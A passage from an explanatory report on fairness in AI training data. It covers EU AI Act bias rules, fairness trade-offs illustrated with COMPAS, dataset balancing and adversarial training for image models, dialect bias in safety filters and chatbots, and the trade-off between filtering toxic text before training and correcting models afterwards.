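Developers may still keep detailed records internally or show them to regulators. The Allen Institute's account of its Olmo 3 pipeline shows that developers can be more open, but even this account does not establish how often each filter wrongly removes text from each dialect.

This lack of detail could become a problem for companies that build high-risk systems on other companies' models. Once the high-risk rules apply, they and their suppliers will have to agree in writing on the information and technical access needed for compliance. A hiring-software company could use that agreement to ask how its supplier filtered the data, though the Act does not guarantee the level of detail described here.

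### Why regulators focus on data, and the main objection

The European Parliament and Council describe finding and correcting bias as a substantial public interest because they want to prevent discrimination before a system affects people. According to an introductory passage of the EU AI Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, historical data can contain bias and a system's output can feed back into its later input. For example, if a moderation system deletes harmless dialect posts and its developer uses those deletions as labels for the next version, the new model learns to treat the old mistakes as correct.

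The main objection is that a model can discriminate even when its training dataset meets a quality standard. Kgomosotho (2025), in *Analysing the EU Ai Act’s Treatment of Algorithmic Discrimination*, discusses this in terms of proxies, features that can stand in for a protected characteristic. Suppose a hiring dataset contains accurate records of 500 women and 500 men, and 200 people in each group are suitable for a job. Of these, 160 men and 100 women have worked without a break. A system that selects for unbroken employment would accept 80% of the suitable men but only 50% of the suitable women, even though both groups are equally represented and every record is correct.

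Article 10 could help here because it requires developers to examine their assumptions and look for biases that may lead to discrimination. A developer who compared employment breaks by gender might notice the problem before training, while a reviewer who checked only for missing groups and wrong labels would find nothing to correct.

Other biases appear only when people use a system. Deman (2026) includes among these automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a program's advice. If recruiters follow the system's ranking without looking at the applications, they will probably miss the suitable women it rejected, and better training data would not change that habit.

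*It’s complicated. The relationship of algorithmic fairness and non-discrimination regulations* (2025) points out that the EU's rules for high-risk systems cover both input data and the monitoring of outputs. It also notes that most of the Act's rules against discrimination apply only to high-risk systems. Developers of other systems may use Article 4a to test for bias but are not required to.

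## Tests of whether curated data makes models fairer, 2016 to 2026

Even with accurate labels and data from every group, a model's errors can be spread unequally between groups if it produces some false alarms and the outcome it predicts is more common in one group. Better data can reduce errors, but people still have to choose how to divide the remaining ones among groups.

### A limit that better data does not remove

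In 2016 journalists at ProPublica examined COMPAS, a commercial program that rates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups, because about the same share of the people who received one went on to reoffend. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both findings could be correct. Her explanation is an identity that holds for any program that sorts people into two classes:

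FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

- *p* is the base rate, the share of the group for whom the outcome occurs.
- PPV is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people for whom the outcome occurs.
- FNR is the false negative rate, the share of people with the outcome whom the program misses.
- FPR is the false positive rate, the share of people without the outcome whom the program flags.

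The formula follows from counting. In a group of *N* people, *pN* have the outcome, and the program correctly flags *pN* × (1 − FNR) of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV) / PPV wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the (1 − *p*)*N* people without the outcome gives the false positive rate.

Suppose a program assesses 1,000 people in each of two groups, with a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in both:

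| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 20% |
| People with the outcome | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| People without the outcome | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, and the program misses the same share of cases in each, but people without the outcome are four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in the other group. Among the 6,150 defendants in the COMPAS data from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Because these rates differed, the two groups' error rates also had to differ at any cut-off where a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both.

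*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) notes that a program that predicts every outcome perfectly is an exception, because its false positive rate is zero in every group. Perfect data does not produce such a program, because no one can predict with certainty from a defendant's file what that person will do over the next two years.

### Which errors to equalise

A developer who can't make the program more accurate has three options, shown here with the same two groups:

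| Kept equal | What differs |
|---|---|
| PPV (80%) and FNR (20%) | False positive rate is 20% in A and 5% in B |
| PPV (80%) and FPR (5%) | Program misses 80% of cases in A and 20% in B |
| FPR (20%) and FNR (20%) | A flag is right 80% of the time in A and 50% in B |

Chouldechova suggests that unequal PPVs may be the best choice in some cases, since a small difference in PPV allows a wide range of error rates. Developers can make this choice by setting a different cut-off for each group. A worked example in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) has base rates of 50% and 30%, and a shared cut-off gives false positive rates of 26.7% and 9.3%. Lowering the cut-off for the second group raises its false positive rate to 26.9% and cuts its false negative rate from 52.6% to 26.6%, close to the first group's 28.2%. By the identity, the second group's PPV falls from 68.5% to about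 54%.

The right fairness measure depends on what happens to the people the program flags. According to the same work, equal false negative rates may matter most for a screening test that leads to a second examination, because a missed case gets no further attention. Equal false positive rates matter more when a flag can put someone in jail. A doctor who applies one cut-off to everyone needs a score that means the same for every patient.

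Some researchers reject the false positive rate as a measure of fairness. A group's rate falls when it gains members who would not reoffend and whom the program does not flag, even though nobody already in the group is treated better. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* adds that making predictions worse can sometimes lower a group's rate, with people then jailed through bad luck rather than because they are the riskiest. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) also rejects equal false positive rates as a test of fairness, but concedes that a high rate can harm a whole community, for instance if each needless detention does more damage in a community that has already had many.

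All of this assumes the recorded outcomes are right, and Chouldechova warns that they may not be. In the figures she cites, US police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so some people recorded as not reoffending probably did. If police catch offenders in one group more often, that group's recorded reoffending rate will be higher even if both groups reoffend at the same rate.

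Labelling errors can also make base rates appear to differ when they don't. Suppose 20% of posts are harmful in both a dialect and the standard language, but annotators also mark a fifth of the harmless dialect posts as harmful. The dialect's recorded base rate becomes 36%. Measured against these labels, a model with a positive predictive value of 0.8 and a false negative rate of 0.2 in both groups would have a false positive rate of 11% for the dialect and 5% for the standard language. Correcting the labels would remove this difference in base rates, but not a real one. Developers therefore have reason to check measured base rates before using the identity to conclude that a gap is unavoidable, as the hospital that used medical spending to measure illness could have done.

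### Balancing gender in image labels

Many developers try to prevent bias by balancing the data so that each label appears equally often with each group. *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) tested this on two collections of photographs: COCO, labelled for 80 kinds of object, and imSitu, labelled for activities. Models trained on such pictures can exaggerate the patterns in them. In imSitu, women appeared cooking twice as often as men, but earlier models predicted cooking for women three times as often as for men.

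The researchers measured exaggeration in three steps. They trained a second program to guess from the labels alone, without the picture, whether it showed a man or a woman. They then trained another to guess from the image model's predictions. Because mistakes in labels make gender harder to guess, they also added random errors to the correct labels until these were only as accurate as the model. The difference between the two success rates is the amplification:

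amplification = success with model's predictions − success with equally inaccurate labels

An amplification of zero would mean that the predictions revealed no more about gender than the labels did. Guessing at random succeeds 50% of the time.

| Collection and method | Pictures of men / women | Success with predictions | Amplification (points) | Model's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, original | 16,225 / 6,601 | 70.5% | 9.9 | 53.8 |
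| COCO, balanced | 3,078 / 3,078 | 63.2% | 10.4 | 42.9 |
| COCO, adversarial training | 16,225 / 6,601 | 64.9% | 4.6 | 52.5 |
| imSitu, original | 14,199 / 10,102 | 76.9% | 20.5 | 40.1 |
| imSitu, balanced | 7,342 / 7,342 | 74.8% | 21.6 | 33.9 |
| imSitu, adversarial training | 14,199 / 10,102 | 62.7% | 6.6 | 37.9 |

Balancing left the amplification almost unchanged. Wang and colleagues think the models relied on unlabelled features of the pictures. If children often appear in cooking pictures, for example, a model can learn to associate children with cooking. Children appear more often with women than with men across the whole collection. The model therefore predicts cooking too often for women, even if equal numbers of men and women cook in the training pictures.

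The balanced version of COCO kept only 27% of the pictures, which made the model much less accurate. This loss probably doesn't explain why balancing failed, because a milder version kept 68% of the pictures and most of the accuracy, and its amplification was still 9.7 points. In the milder version, no object appeared more than about twice as often with one gender as with the other.

Adversarial training worked much better. A "critic" tries to guess gender from the model's internal representation of a picture, and the model's training penalises it when the critic succeeds:

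model's loss = error on the task − λ × critic's error

A higher λ puts more weight on hiding gender. This more than halved the amplification on COCO and cut it by about two thirds on imSitu, while lowering F1 by 1.2 and 2.3 points respectively. Even blacking out the people in COCO's pictures entirely was less effective. It left an amplification of 5.3 points, because the surroundings still held clues to gender, and made the model much less accurate.

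The experiment measures how much gender affects a model's predictions, not whether the model treats people unfairly. For example, a model that correctly identifies a necktie also gives a clue to the wearer's gender. Equal counts did not stop models from using gender, but the results don't show whether men or women suffered more errors.

### Balancing the data behind CLIP

CLIP, the model that many developers use to filter captioned images, is trained on far larger collections. *CLIP the Bias* (Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether balancing works at that scale and whether it matters at what point in training the model receives the balanced data. The researchers trained more than 150 models, most on a billion image-caption pairs. An algorithm selected about 90% of the pairs so that men and women appeared equally often and neither was linked to particular occupations.

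They distinguished two kinds of bias. Representation bias is a tendency to choose "man" over "woman" (or the reverse) for pictures that give no evidence of either. Association bias is a link between gender and something else, such as an occupation:

association bias = |average score for "nurse" among men − average score for "nurse" among women|

Representation bias depended mainly on the data a model saw last, even if that data made up only 10% of training. Association bias changed gradually with the total time spent on balanced data, whether that came first or last. A developer can therefore largely correct a general preference for "man" with a short final stage of training on balanced data, but not a link between men and pilots.

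The researchers also tried removing links between gender and related objects, such as computers and briefcases, in case these carried the stereotype indirectly. Compared with balancing occupations alone, this reduced representation bias but increased association bias. They suggest that the algorithm had too many conditions to satisfy at once.

Balancing did not make the models worse at recognising men and women. It improved their average results at classifying pictures but made them worse at matching pictures to captions. The balanced data contained fewer pictures of people, which matters little for tests on animals and objects but more for COCO, where over 40% of the examples include people.

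Balancing no longer reduced accuracy when the researchers used better data and a newer model design. They trained two versions of SigLIP, a successor to CLIP, on ten billion pairs that had passed a quality filter, one with balancing and one without. The balanced model scored 77.5% on ImageNet, compared with 77.0% for the other. The researchers also showed each model one man and one woman and asked which was, for example, the nurse. For the occupation with the largest bias, the model trained without balancing chose one gender 69% of the time in one test, compared with 65% for the balanced model. The remaining bias was large, and Alabdulmohsin and colleagues conclude that balancing helps but is not enough by itself.

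### Dialects in image-safety filters

Balancing can work much better when the main problem is that a group is missing. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) tested safety filters that check requests to image generators. They had an AI model translate 4,616 requests into African American, Chicano, Colloquial Singaporean, Indian and Jamaican English, and compared how the filters treated each version.

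One widely available filter, NSFW-T, flagged 15.6% of harmless requests in standard American English, 32.4% in African American English (AAE) and 43.8% in Chicano English, but only 8.0% in Jamaican English. OpenAI's moderation service missed more harmful requests in some dialects than in the standard language. It caught 30.0% in standard English and 25.4% in Jamaican English. In a smaller test, it caught 31.9% in Standard German and 24.1% in Bavarian.

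To test whether NSFW-T raised false alarms just because the text was unfamiliar, the researchers added random typing errors to the standard requests until their embeddings had shifted as much as those of the dialect versions. On average, this changed the false positive rate by less than half a percentage point, so something more specific caused the false alarms. Dialect may not have been the only cause. One translation also made the request less formal, changing "dynamic jump trick" to "doing a sick jump trick and stuff". Native speakers did not check the translations.

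The researchers then trained their own filter on mixtures of standard and dialect requests, always with the same total number of examples. They compared three ways to train on unbalanced data:

- **Ordinary training** minimises the average error over all examples. If 99% of the examples have an average loss of 0.1 and the rest 0.5, the overall average is only 0.104, so the model has little incentive to improve on the rest.
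- **Balanced sampling** keeps the same dataset but draws equally from each group in every training step, which means repeating the rare examples.
- **GroupDRO** (group distributionally robust optimisation) also draws equally, but minimises the loss of the worst-off group, which is 0.5 here.

The groups were the twelve combinations of language variety and harmful or harmless content. Each result is an average over ten training runs:

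| Share of standard English | Method | Accuracy for worst group | Average false positive gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Ordinary | 68.2% | 11.5 |
| 99.5% | Ordinary | 84.6% | 5.2 |
| 99.5% | Balanced sampling | 90.8% | 3.0 |
| 99.5% | GroupDRO | 91.5% | 2.9 |
| 99% | Ordinary | 99.5% | 0.1 |
| One sixth (balanced data) | Ordinary | 99.95% | 0.0 |

Kim and colleagues attribute the improvement at 99.5% to balanced sampling rather than to GroupDRO's focus on the worst group. But accuracy had standard deviations of 17 to 20 percentage points between runs, so ten runs can't clearly separate any of the three methods.

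The effect of adding dialect examples is much clearer. Going from 100% to 99% standard English added only about 40 dialect requests to a training set of roughly 4,150, and this nearly closed the gap. Real dialects would probably need many more. The same AI model translated both the training and the test requests, and the harmful and harmless requests came from different collections, which may have made them easy to tell apart.

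Wang and colleagues balanced labels that were already plentiful and left the hidden cues in place, while Kim and colleagues added a kind of text that the filter had not been trained on. Developers should therefore check whether a group has too few examples or misleading ones before balancing the data.

### English-only and global images

Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) found more mixed effects from broader data in *No Filter*. They trained versions of SigLIP on ten billion examples each, with either English captions only or captions from around the world translated into English. The English-only models sometimes mistook foreign landmarks for similar ones in English-speaking countries, such as Iran's Milad Tower for Canada's CN Tower.

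The researchers also tested the models on photographs of household objects from 63 countries. The English-only model recognised 29.9% of objects from households with a monthly income of up to $200 and 62.4% of objects from the richest group. Training on global data narrowed this gap from 32.5 to 27.4 percentage points, which suggests that the language filter was only one cause.

ImageNet gave the opposite ranking, because most of its pictures come from a few Western countries. A developer who used only this popular test would have chosen the English-only data. The researchers then changed the order in which models saw the two kinds of data:

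| Training data | Landmarks worldwide | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 43.8% | 70.4% |
| Global only | 49.5% | 68.2% |
| English, then global for the last sixth | 46.2% | 68.5% |
| English, then global for the last third | 49.2% | 68.4% |
| Global, then English for the last sixth | 45.9% | 70.3% |
| Equal mixture throughout | 48.3% | 69.7% |

Pouget and colleagues recommend training on global data first, because a later stage of English training restored the ImageNet score while keeping some of the gain on landmarks. They also state that models trained first on English can't catch up on culturally diverse tests. Their landmark results don't support that, since a model trained on English and then on global data for the last third of training came within 0.3 points of one trained only on global data. Starting with global data did give a better trade-off between ImageNet and landmarks.

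Global data kept its advantage after a quality filter removed about 60% of it. That filter was itself trained on global data, unlike the version of CLIP used to filter many public collections. Breadth can also help more generally. Wiedmann and colleagues got the best overall results on image-and-text tasks when they kept a wide range of examples instead of filtering aggressively, though this was not a test of fairness.

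### Removing toxic text and adding it back

Harm filters remove some groups' writing more than others', but counting deleted pages does not show how filtering affects a model. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) measured how a model changes when developers reduce its toxicity after pretraining. They tested four methods on GPT-2, an early language model. One was further training on text labelled non-toxic, and the others used a classifier or a second model to steer or select the output.

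All four methods reduced toxicity. The researchers measured side effects by perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. With one steering method, perplexity doubled on harmless tweets in English associated with white Americans and rose by a factor of 4.3 on harmless tweets containing words for minority identities, such as "gay" or "Muslim". Stronger settings of another steering method widened the gap between dialects. GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on AAE as on white-aligned English before correction, and almost 400 times as high at the strongest setting. Few developers would use such an extreme setting, but the gap grew with the strength of every method.

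Crowdworkers found the same pattern when they compared the corrected models' text with GPT-2's. The corrected models changed the subject more often and wrote less fluently when they continued tweets in AAE than when they continued tweets in white-aligned English. Xu and colleagues trace this to the labels used for the correction, which marked too much AAE and too many mentions of minorities as toxic. Correcting a model later therefore does not avoid the problem of biased curation if the labels used to correct it are also biased.

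*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports that filtering toxic text out before training makes a model less likely to produce such text but also worse at recognising it. Fine-tuning (further training for a particular task) reduced the effects of filters and other choices about pretraining data but did not eliminate them.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, took this further by deliberately adding toxic text. They trained models with one billion parameters on a fixed amount of C4, and added posts from 4chan, a forum known for abusive content, until these made up between 0% and 25% of the data. They then tried several methods of making the models less toxic. The scores below run from 0 to 100, and higher means more toxic:

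| Correction after pretraining | C4 only | With 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on good answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferred answers (DPO) | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained on 4chan data was more toxic at first than the model trained without it, but less toxic with every correction method. The 4chan data helped most with steering, which finds a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to toxicity and shifts the activity the opposite way as the model generates text.

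The explanation concerns how models store concepts. A model has more concepts to represent than separate directions in which to store them, so some overlap. Li and colleagues measured the overlap as the largest absolute cosine similarity between one concept's direction and any other's:

overlap = max |v₁ · vⱼ|

If toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with, say, medicine, steering away from toxicity also disrupts medical text. In a tiny model trained on artificial data, the overlap for a rare concept fell as the researchers added examples of it. In the larger models, 4chan data made toxicity easier to detect from the models' internal activity, which fits the same explanation.

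The benefit of steering peaked at about 10% 4chan data and then shrank. Strong steering made both versions of the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, and it harmed the version trained with 4chan data more. Weak steering did little harm to either. Li and colleagues note that developers would have to find the right amount for their own models.

The researchers measured toxicity, not equal treatment. They scored it with Perspective, whose labels can be biased against AAE, and did not compare results by dialect. Xu and colleagues found that such corrections suppress certain words and topics, and a model could score well on this test by avoiding them.

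### Dialect bias after post-training

Modern chatbots go through more extensive post-training than these experimental models and seldom insult a group openly. Hofmann and colleagues (2024) looked for bias that users would not see in a direct answer. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) describes their method, called matched guise probing. Hofmann's team gave models pairs of tweets with the same meaning, one in African American English (AAE) and one in standard American English, and asked about the writer's character, job and likely criminal sentence without mentioning race.

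The models included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which had both been through post-training. The models linked the tweets in African American English (AAE) to more negative adjectives, less prestigious jobs and greater criminality. A model that answers politely about a group may therefore still treat its members' language unfairly.

Harvey and colleagues question how much of the difference came from dialect. Crowdworkers had written the standard versions from the AAE originals and were told to expand abbreviations, correct punctuation and remove emoticons. Many also removed swear words, against the instructions. In more than 10% of pairs, the AAE tweet contained more swearing than the standard version. A model might judge the writer of an informal, profane tweet more harshly in any dialect, so the test probably overstates the effect of dialect.

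Later studies examined how chatbots reply to different dialects. Fleisig and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 texts in ten varieties of English and asked native speakers to assess the replies. The speakers found more stereotypes and condescension in replies to the less prestigious varieties. Harvey and colleagues tested Rufus, Amazon's shopping chatbot, with generated questions in several dialects. Rufus gave worse answers to questions in minority dialects, and typing errors widened the gap. Worse answers affect customers more directly than the adjectives a model would choose to describe the writer of a tweet.

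The evidence so far establishes that some dialect bias survives post-training, but none of these comparisons shows whether post-training reduced the underlying bias, left it unchanged or made it worse. GPT-2 and GPT-4 differ in size, data and much else, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of post-training. A fairer test would compare one model before and after post-training, using pairs matched for formality and profanity. Harvey and colleagues suspect that post-training and related safety steps can make dialect bias worse, because filters remove a disproportionate amount of text by and about minorities.

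### The case for curating first and the case for correcting later

Supporters of curating data first can argue that a late correction may hide a problem without removing it. Li and colleagues cite research showing that post-training bypassed a model's mechanism for producing toxic text but left it intact, and other research showing that further fine-tuning undid safety training even without harmful intent. Many companies fine-tune models built by others, so they could remove a correction without noticing. The gradual change in association bias also supports curating first, and Alabdulmohsin and colleagues recommend balanced data from the start. Kim and colleagues' result is further support, because 40 translated requests helped with dialects more than any change to the training method.

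One argument for correcting bias after pretraining is that developers can't balance cues nobody has labelled, and may not yet know who will use the model or which errors will do the most harm. For instance, they can't choose between equalizing false positives and equalizing false negatives until they know the particular use. Later correction can also take less computation. Pouget and colleagues found that 50,000 steps of additional training were often enough to shift the balance between Western and global tests, while training a new model took more than twelve times as much computation. Adversarial training reduced gender amplification where balancing the data had failed, and Li and colleagues' models were easier to correct because their training data still included toxic text.

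These results give stronger support for adding missing groups early than for removing unwanted text early. A developer who keeps harmful text can still train a model to recognise and avoid it, but a developer who deletes a dialect along with the insults has to collect that dialect again. The argument for keeping harmful text is weaker when a developer releases a model without correction, since the uncorrected model trained on 4chan was the most toxic in Li and colleagues' comparison.

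Ziems and colleagues argue for attention to people's needs at every stage of development instead of a brief effort in post-training. Wang and colleagues combined two stages by applying adversarial training to a balanced version of COCO. This produced the lowest bias amplification of any method they tested on COCO, at 2.5 points, but the model's F1 fell from 53.8 to 39.0, mostly because balancing had discarded nearly three quarters of the images.
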